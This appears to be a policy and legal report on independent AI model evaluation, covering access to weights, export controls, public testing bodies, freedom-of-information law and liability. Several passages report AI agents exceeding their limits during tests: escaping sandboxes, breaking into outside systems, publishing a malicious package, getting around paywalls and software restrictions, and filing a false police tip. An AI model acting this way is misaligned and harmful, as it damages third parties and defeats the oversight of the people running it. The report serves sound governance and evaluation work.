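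Legal form has some effect on whether an evaluator could afford to hold model weights, because a public benefit corporation could raise the money from investors. But a developer would still not be obliged to hand over the weights.

### Testing on the developer's machines

Even if the developer keeps the weights, evaluators can still do much of what they could do with them. The developer can let an evaluator retrain a model through an online service, or provide a version without the usual refusals. It can also run the evaluator's code on its own computers and return measurements of the model's internal activity. Goodfire's researchers are analysing the internals of OpenAI's models in roughly this way.

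The main drawback is that the developer controls the equipment. The developer may be able to see the evaluator's private questions and could later train a model on them. It could also supply a different version from the one it plans to release, or refuse a request for more computing time when the results call for further testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replicating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact original procedure, which evaluators often find hard to obtain.

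Evaluators have to take a lot on trust for now, though a contract can address some of these problems. The evaluator could ask the developer to delete its questions after the test and to state in writing exactly which version of the model was tested. Secure hardware could in principle hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, but someone would still have to check that the hardware was running the right model.

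### Models with open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An evaluator can test such a model without asking permission, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The evaluator signs no confidentiality agreement, and nobody can redact its report. It can also retrain the model to find out how easily a criminal could remove the safeguards, which matters because criminals can download the same weights.

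The evaluator still has to rent or buy computers, and it usually gets the model only after release, when the developer can't withdraw every copy if the evaluator finds something dangerous. The evaluator also sees none of the developer's internal documents, so although it learns a lot about the model, it learns little about how the developer behaves.

The hypothetical evaluator could build a programme around open models without depending on any developer's goodwill. It could also more easily publish everything, which suits a charity. But it could not examine closed models, which are usually the most capable and whose risks the public knows least about.

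### Do export controls stop foreign evaluators?

US export controls could stop a foreign evaluator, or an American evaluator's foreign staff, from receiving weights. Sending controlled technology abroad counts as an export, and so does showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. The rule exempts permanent residents and people with asylum, but not researchers on work visas. An American evaluator could therefore need a licence even if the weights never left its office.

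In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for recipients in close allies, including Britain and Italy. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It can still require a licence for a particular item by notifying the company, so an evaluator should ask the developer whether the specific model needs one.

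Suppose the invented evaluator were a UK charity. An American developer that sent it the weights would be exporting them to Britain. If the charity's researchers only sent questions to a model on a server in Virginia, no weights would cross the border, and the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export of the software. This gives developers one more reason to keep testing on their own machines, although the department could still attach conditions to a particular model.

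Some technical information about pathogens, missiles or nuclear equipment is itself controlled, and an evaluator that tests for dangerous abilities is trying to get that kind of information from the model. The evaluator may therefore need to limit which staff can read the model's answers.

American export controls exempt the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. Companies and charities can both use this exemption. A developer may check a draft for its own confidential information, but the evaluator could lose the exemption if the developer has a broader power to block publication. The controls generally do not cover weights that a developer has already published for everyone.

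### Did legal form set any of the terms?

The evaluators' legal forms do not appear to have determined any of the published terms. OpenAI agreed to similar conditions with Apollo, a company, and Transluce, a 501(c)(3). Both must accept the redaction of confidential information, but they may publish their own conclusions and explain how the redactions affected their work. Transluce has the shorter pilot and cannot publish results on internal-only models, but American nonprofit law requires neither limit.

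METR is an even better comparison because its terms changed while its legal form stayed the same. In June it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test. It had already published the Frontier Risk Report, which no company could veto. By October, Anthropic had agreed with METR to limit redactions to narrow categories. METR's growing reputation and public pressure after the summer's incidents are more likely explanations for these changes than its tax status.

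METR's own confidentiality policy also forbids staff from commenting on a developer based on non-public information, except in official communications. Nonprofit status doesn't require this policy, so METR could drop it without IRS approval, and a company could adopt the same one.

Legal form can affect which terms an evaluator should accept. If a charity agreed to let a developer remove nearly all its evidence, the test might no longer count as charitable research, a risk a company would not face by signing the same contract. The charity therefore has a legal reason to insist on narrow redactions, though the developer can still offer the work to someone else.

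A developer might also worry about how a company with products to sell, such as Apollo, could use the developer's secrets. A developer could also buy a company that assesses it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A developer couldn't buy METR or Transluce in the same way, because they are charities and have no shares to sell.

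## What can a public testing body do that a nonprofit cannot?

A public testing body can work with classified information and, if a statute allows it, can order a developer to open its models for inspection. Of the three main public bodies, only the EU AI Office has the power to give such orders. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models by agreement with developers, much as METR does. In 2026, however, the American government used export law to take a developer's models off the market.

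### Three public bodies

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Legal basis | A government decision of 2023 | A departmental decision, under NIST's general powers | A Commission decision of 2024, with powers from the EU AI Act |
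| Money | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 | About €46 million to set it up |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Probably a few dozen | More than 140 in mid-2026 |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Compulsory since August 2026 |

The British government announced its institute in a November 2023 policy paper and said there that the institute was not a regulator. The institute has no statute of its own. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for British testing in September 2026, no law required it to do so.

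CAISI's legal basis is equally thin. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute survived because NIST already had general authority to develop measurements and voluntary standards.

A minister or a commerce secretary could close either body without a new law. A charity is more secure in this respect, because no minister can abolish it.

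The AI Office is better protected, since its powers come from an act that only the EU's legislators can repeal. But few of its staff work on frontier models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that just over 40 belonged to its AI safety unit, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people in July. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

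Public bodies don't always have more money than nonprofits, either. The British institute's budget is more than six times the invented evaluator's, but CAISI's 2024 allowance only matched the evaluator's budget. In six months of 2026, donors committed about seven times that allowance to METR.

### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of task. It sets stricter rules for those that may pose "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group.

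Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over the technical documents that the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn the developer of the possible fines.

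If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, the office may also talk with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

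The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines access very broadly. The Commission may demand:

- the source code and the model weights
- access to the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The Commission can set a deadline and specify how fast the model must respond. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which would keep test questions private.

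A nonprofit would need the developer's consent for each of these things, while the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

Under Article 93, once the office finds a problem, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. For example, a developer under investigation could offer to keep embedded evaluators it had accepted voluntarily, and the Commission could then legally require it to keep them.

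Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for breaking the rules for general-purpose models, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation, or disobeying an order under article 93. Christoph estimates the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million.

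Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally must act within five years of the conduct, although each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before opening formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious harm.

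The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed partly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to article 92. For the AI Office, the main effect is more work, because it now also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models and AI systems inside the largest online platforms.

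### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has used article 91 to request information, but it has announced no compulsory evaluation and no fine. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office asked how developers protect their models, allow independent outside testing and monitor models after release. The requests could help private evaluators, because a developer that allows no outside testing now has to explain this to a regulator.

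The AI Office made more pointed requests after that summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three organizations' systems. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

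*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open the investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The voluntary phase had limits. Soares notes that OpenAI did not submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission acknowledged the failure, but it could not yet fine OpenAI in May.

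### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The Commission and some legal experts disagree about whether the AI Office can investigate what a model does before its release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the summer's incidents happened during internal tests.

The Commission argues that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places a product on the market. Applying it to an unreleased model therefore raises difficult questions of interpretation.

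Both readings have some support in the text. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has affected the real world. But the developers meant to run their tests in closed environments, and the drafters probably meant deliberate trials. The Commission's best argument may be that a company already selling advanced models in the EU has a continuing duty to assess their risks, including while it develops new versions.

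The answer matters for oversight because METR considers AI agents used inside companies an important source of risk. If the narrow reading prevails, METR's staff at Anthropic could examine unreleased models by invitation, but the AI Office would have no legal power to examine them. A developer could also avoid a compulsory evaluation by never offering its most capable model in Europe.

### Voluntary access in the United States

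President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that calls for early government access to the most capable models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on a classified benchmark of the models' hacking abilities. NIST helps design the scheme, but its AI center, CAISI, does not make the final decision.

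Under the executive order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that access comes with protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. A clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* bars reading the order as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

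The government had other ways to control a release. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in Lawfare, argued that the scheme had become a licensing system in practice.

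That description seems fair, because a developer may legally refuse to share a model but now knows that the same government can stop it from selling one. Export controls let officials block a model but, unlike the European powers, do not entitle them to inspect it. They also give developers less protection. A developer can challenge a European fine in court, but American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agencies' actions.

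*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House does not want a larger testing bureaucracy and prefers the industry to police itself. One official said that the leading companies first had to agree on what they wanted. This leaves room for private evaluators, though some officials and executives consider the existing ones too close to the developers.

### What a government can offer its testers

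Access to classified knowledge is the advantage a nonprofit would find hardest to copy. SecureBio can compare a model's answers with published science, but it would need government permission to compare them with secret records of a past weapons programme. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some private staff can get security clearances, but that large-scale private work with classified material is difficult, and in some fields impossible for the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating the need for secrets, since many useful tests of biological risk require no clearance.

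A government may already have guarded buildings, vetted staff and secure networks. A public body can share the cost of these with the rest of the state, while a nonprofit would have to pay for its own. The British institute can also use national supercomputers, which few charities could afford to build.

Publicly funded testers don't need to ask developers for fees or donors for grants, but those in Britain still have much the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers.

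Governments can also agree on common methods. Public institutes from nine countries and the EU belong to a network that finished its first guide for third-party evaluators in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. Nonprofits can write such guides, but they cannot commit a government to using them.

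### Ministers' priorities and government pay

Public testers have to follow changes in government policy. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would focus on crime and national security instead of bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name.

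Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a narrower mandate can help a small team concentrate on the worst dangers, and both institutes kept testing models. But a charity's purposes are harder to change. A British charitable company generally needs the Charity Commission's consent to alter them, while a minister can redirect the AI Security Institute with an announcement.

Pay scales make it hard for public bodies to hire the people they need. The British institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what a senior researcher can earn at a frontier developer. Most American federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in basic pay that year. A 501(c)(3) may benchmark its salaries against those at AI companies, but ordinary federal pay rules would keep CAISI's salaries far below that level.

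A state also has its own interests in AI. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might rather quietly exploit a model's new hacking ability than tell the developer to remove it. CAISI tests American models and also defends American companies against foreign rules. The AI Office both promotes and regulates AI in Europe, and its lead scientific adviser works on both. This doesn't prove that the results are biased, but a tester that takes no money from industry can still have reasons to want a particular result.

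Public bodies may also keep a finding secret longer than a charity could. A charity usually has to publish something useful to justify its status, but CAISI could spend a year on classified tests without risking its legal status. The public would then benefit only if officials acted on the results.

### What freedom-of-information laws reveal

People can demand documents from a public testing body, but generally not from a private evaluator. However, the exemptions to this right are wide and cover much of what AI testers hold.

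| Law | Who may ask | Time to answer | Main exemptions for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Anyone | 20 working days | National security, information given in confidence, commercial interests, unfinished research |
| US Freedom of Information Act | Anyone, with a few exceptions | 20 working days | Classified material, trade secrets and confidential business information, internal advice |
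| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | EU citizens and residents | 15 working days | Public security, commercial interests, inspections and investigations |

Suppose a journalist asked the UK AI Security Institute for its report on an unreleased model. The institute could withhold details that the developer had supplied in confidence. It could withhold commercially sensitive conclusions only if the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in disclosure. It could withhold any material from an intelligence agency without weighing the public interest. It could also refuse the whole request if finding the documents would take more than 24 hours of staff time.

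American law gives developers particularly strong protection. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that an agency may withhold business information that a company customarily keeps private and has given to the government under an assurance of privacy, without showing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. If CAISI tests a model under a cooperative research agreement, federal law also allows it to protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. Even the rules of the June scheme are hard to obtain, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme.

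The European Commission can usually refuse to release the file of an open investigation. Its implementing regulation also forbids it, with narrow exceptions, to disclose business secrets obtained for a fining procedure. A developer that wants to keep something secret may have to justify the claim for each document and supply an edited version.

The right to appeal a public body's response to an information request is probably more valuable than the response itself. If the body refuses the request, a journalist can appeal to the Information Commissioner in Britain or go to court in the United States. Someone who doubts Anthropic's redactions in a METR report has no such remedy, because the redactions depend on a private contract.

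These laws can also partly cover a private evaluator that works for a government. If the invented evaluator sent CAISI a report, the copy in CAISI's files would be open to requests. If a federal grant paid for published research that an agency later used to make a binding rule, anyone could request the underlying data, and the agency might have to obtain it from the evaluator. The federal rule on grants to nonprofits excludes trade secrets but could still cover an evaluator's raw scores.

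### Private experts with the Commission's powers

Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A private evaluator appointed this way could get access that no developer would have granted it. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, and can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

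The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists several people from the evaluators in this report, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Miles Brundage of AVERI, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. Apollo is a company and the other three organizations are 501(c)(3)s, so neither legal form kept these people off the panel.

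The independence requirement is harder to meet. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert for having such a contract, and it does not distinguish between paid and unpaid contracts.

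If the invented evaluator accepted the developer's 3 million in March, the Commission would have to consider that contract when choosing an expert in October, even for an evaluation of a different company's model. METR would not have taken a fee, but its access agreements are also contracts, and a developer might argue that free tokens are shared resources. Apollo might face a further objection because the Act requires independence from providers of AI systems, and Apollo's monitoring product may count as an AI system. A developer can raise such concerns with the Commission, which can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

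These rules could leave the Commission with few candidates, since the people who know frontier models best have usually worked with their developers. If the Commission read the rules very strictly, it would favour academics with no recent access to the models. It would do better to exclude experts with large fees from a developer or shares in one, and to accept those whose only tie is an access agreement.

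An appointed expert must keep the developer's secrets and maintain proper security. It would report to the Commission and could not simply publish its findings. This could be awkward for a UK charity, whose research normally has to reach the public. But the charity would find this work easier to justify than a confidential test commissioned by the developer, because the Commission could use the report to protect people.

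### Licensed verification organizations

Some reformers want governments to license private evaluators and let them do most of the checking. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a system in which a government decides what safety results it wants, then licenses "independent verification organizations" to check whether AI products achieve them. Fathom, a 501(c)(3) that takes no corporate donations, is the proposal's main advocate.

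Developers might not have to take part. Fathom suggests giving those that take part a better reputation, insurance cover and some protection from lawsuits. It expects licensed organizations to compete by inventing better tests, which would let the system adapt to changes in AI faster than a government could by writing detailed rules.

Competition could also weaken testing, because developers who chose and paid their verifiers might prefer the most lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Protection from lawsuits would give them even more reason to do so. The government could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers itself, repeating a sample of their tests and withdrawing licences for poor work. But it would then have to hire many of the experts that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

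The market is also small. Participants in a workshop Fathom held in February 2026 said that demand for independent checks was still weak and venture investors were hesitant. A licence with legal benefits might create demand, but if it were voluntary, it might attract only developers that expected to pass.

Nonprofits could hold these licences unless the law reserved them for companies, as some reported drafts of an American bill would have done. A licence might also strengthen an American nonprofit's claim to tax exemption by helping it show that it lessens the burdens of government, something the steel auditor could not show. But if developers still paid for the tests and received legal protection in return, the IRS could object that the work mainly served the developers' private interests. The nonprofit's claim would be much stronger if the government chose the models, paid for the tests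 and published the results.

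## Who is liable when a test causes harm?

People can sue an evaluator of any legal form for harm that its tests cause. The form mainly affects whether they can also collect from the personal assets of the people who run it. Governments have some legal immunity that private evaluators lack.

| Situation | Likely claimant | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without permission | The developer, or whoever owns the computers | Computer-misuse law, copyright law, terms of service |
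| Leaking confidential information | The developer | Breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets |
| Publishing a damaging finding that proves wrong | The developer | Defamation or product disparagement |
| Clearing a model that later causes harm | Injured people, or customers who relied on the report | Negligence |
| A test that affects outsiders | The owner of the affected website or network | Computer-misuse law, negligence |

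### Testing without permission

An evaluator with an access agreement faces little risk of liability as long as it stays within the agreement. An evaluator that tests a public chatbot as an ordinary customer, perhaps because the developer refused to cooperate, faces a greater risk.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids access to a computer without authorization. A company can usually sue under it if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the Act by misusing a database he was entitled to search. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers testing job sites for discrimination would not break it merely by opening fake accounts against the sites' terms. An evaluator is therefore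 probably safe from the CFAA if it asks a chatbot forbidden questions through its own account, but not if it borrows someone else's password.

The US Justice Department has also moved away from prosecuting good-faith security research (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*), but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

British and Italian law are stricter. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime even if it does no damage, and Parliament passed it without a defence for well-meant research. In December 2025 ministers said they wanted to add one for security researchers. Italy's highest court has convicted people who had a valid login but ignored the owner's limits on its use, so an Italian evaluator could not rely on the *Van Buren* argument.

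American copyright law separately forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, with an exemption for security research. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused researchers' request for another exemption to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office's reasoning was fairly reassuring, though, because it found that the researchers' problem came mainly from developers' terms of service and account bans rather than the rule on locks.

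A developer's terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, but an evaluator has to try this to find out whether they work. The developer could sue for breach of contract but would struggle to prove a loss. It would more likely close the account, which costs it nothing and ends the test.

### The proposed safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Because malicious users might pose as researchers, the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

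At a workshop that October, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover security testing of software but need to cover other risks explicitly, such as discrimination and harmful outputs, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, for example, has not found a security flaw in the usual sense.

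Companies have adopted part of the proposal. OpenAI had promised not to sue security researchers, and it extended that promise to some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet certain conditions. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, and they must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply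 with the EU AI Act, so a signatory that sued an honest evaluator would have to explain the lawsuit to the AI Office.

Legislators have done more for security researchers than for AI evaluators. Portugal, for example, changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect people who look for security flaws in the public interest and report them promptly.

A developer's promise also binds only the developer. If an evaluator's test spills over into another company's network, that company can still sue.

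### Leaking confidential information

An evaluator that leaks a developer's secrets has usually broken its confidentiality agreement, and the developer can sue for the resulting loss. The developer can also sue for misuse of trade secrets. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, an American court may award additional damages of up to twice the proven amount.

Carelessness can also cause financial losses. If someone steals an evaluator's API key, as happened to METR, somebody has to pay for the credits the thieves use, so an access agreement should state who bears the loss. A leak of a new training method could cost a developer far more than the hypothetical evaluator owns.

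An American evaluator may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. EU and British law also protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but none of these laws allows an evaluator to publish whatever it considers important.

An evaluator can also be liable for receiving a trade secret from a developer's employee. If the evaluator knew, or should have known, that the employee had no right to share the secret, the developer could sue both of them.

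### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

It is not always clear what an employee may share. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

In a public statement, OpenAI accused all three of having "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" but did not give details (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

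NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had put nothing in writing and had not identified any message. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

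The three replied at more length on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each had a separate explanation:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood, while the company was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation.
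- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang's case did not involve an evaluator. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

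OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages in dispute. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI included METR among its embedded evaluators in November. But other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how its staff may work with outside safety organizations. An evaluator could ask for its access agreement to list the employees who may share information and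 the channels they should use, which would protect both the employees and the evaluator.

### Publishing a damaging finding that proves wrong

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator reports that a model can help amateurs make a pathogen, the developer loses customers, and the evaluator then finds a mistake in its scoring. The developer could sue for defamation or for disparaging its product.

A frontier developer that sued a nonprofit evaluator for publishing a false finding would probably lose in the United States. In a 1970 review, the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments heard through Bose's loudspeakers tended to wander "about the room". A trial judge found this false and awarded Bose about $115,000. The Supreme Court ruled against Bose in 1984 because Bose had not shown that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A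 frontier developer is at least as prominent as Bose was, so it would almost certainly have to meet the same standard.

English defamation law is harder on the publisher because the evaluator would have to prove that its finding was true, or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. But a company that sues must first show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss, and statements in peer-reviewed scientific journals have special protection. In Italy, defamation can be a crime as well as a ground for damages, and an evaluator would need to show that it had checked its facts carefully, written about a matter of public interest and used measured language.

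These rules apply equally to charities and companies. Either kind of evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing its methods, letting the developer check the facts and stating its uncertainty. A developer would have trouble disproving an estimate like METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a very wide margin of error.

### Clearing a model that later causes harm

An evaluator might face a more worrying claim from someone injured by a model it had judged safe. Courts have heard similar claims against inspectors of products, ships and aircraft.

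In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), an American court allowed a claim to go ahead against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. An inspector that takes on a safety check for someone else can owe a duty of care to strangers if its carelessness increases the danger or if others rely on the check.

The English cases are particularly relevant because they involve nonprofits. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a classification society, which inspects ships, let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs. It sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because it was an independent nonprofit that worked for safety at sea. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal let a passenger injured in a light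 aircraft sue the inspector who had approved it and the association that had authorized the inspector. The association was also a nonprofit, so the outcomes seem to differ because the passenger was physically injured, while the cargo's owners lost only property.

Company-level audits carry a similar risk. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in its work for PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV had assessed PIP's quality system but not tested the implants.

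An AI evaluator would still have good defences. In *Perrett*, the aircraft could not legally fly without the inspector's approval, but a developer can usually release a model whatever an evaluator concludes. The victim would also have to show that a careful test would have found the danger and that the developer would have acted on the finding. If the victim had lost only money, American and English courts would be more reluctant to hold the evaluator liable for a report it wrote for somebody else.

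An evaluator can defend the statement "in 40 hours of testing, we found no evidence that this version could do the task" much more easily than "this model is safe". Selling a safety certificate would expose the hypothetical evaluator to more liability than any other project it has considered, because customers would be encouraged to rely on the certificate.

### Tests that affect outsiders

A test can also harm people who have no connection with the developer or the evaluator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. These were the developer's own tests and internal work, so the affected agencies would have looked to Anthropic. If the hypothetical evaluator had been running the models, they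 could have brought the same claims against it:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This looks most like hacking, and the server's owner could sue under computer-misuse law.
- Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The owner might claim the fee as well as damages for unauthorized access.
- Claude submitted sensitive forms. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. A person who knowingly makes a false report commits a crime, but neither Anthropic nor an evaluator in its place would have known about the tip. If the police had detained somebody because of it, that person might have sued for negligence.
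- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in Anthropic's own software. That alone probably gives no outsider a claim, though it could break the services' terms.

Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, which would also keep any damages small.

Anthropic had earlier disclosed more serious incidents that involved an outside evaluator. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them Claude broke into real systems, which belonged to three organizations. The tests ran in an environment owned by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one run it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In others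 it reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in the same partner's tests.

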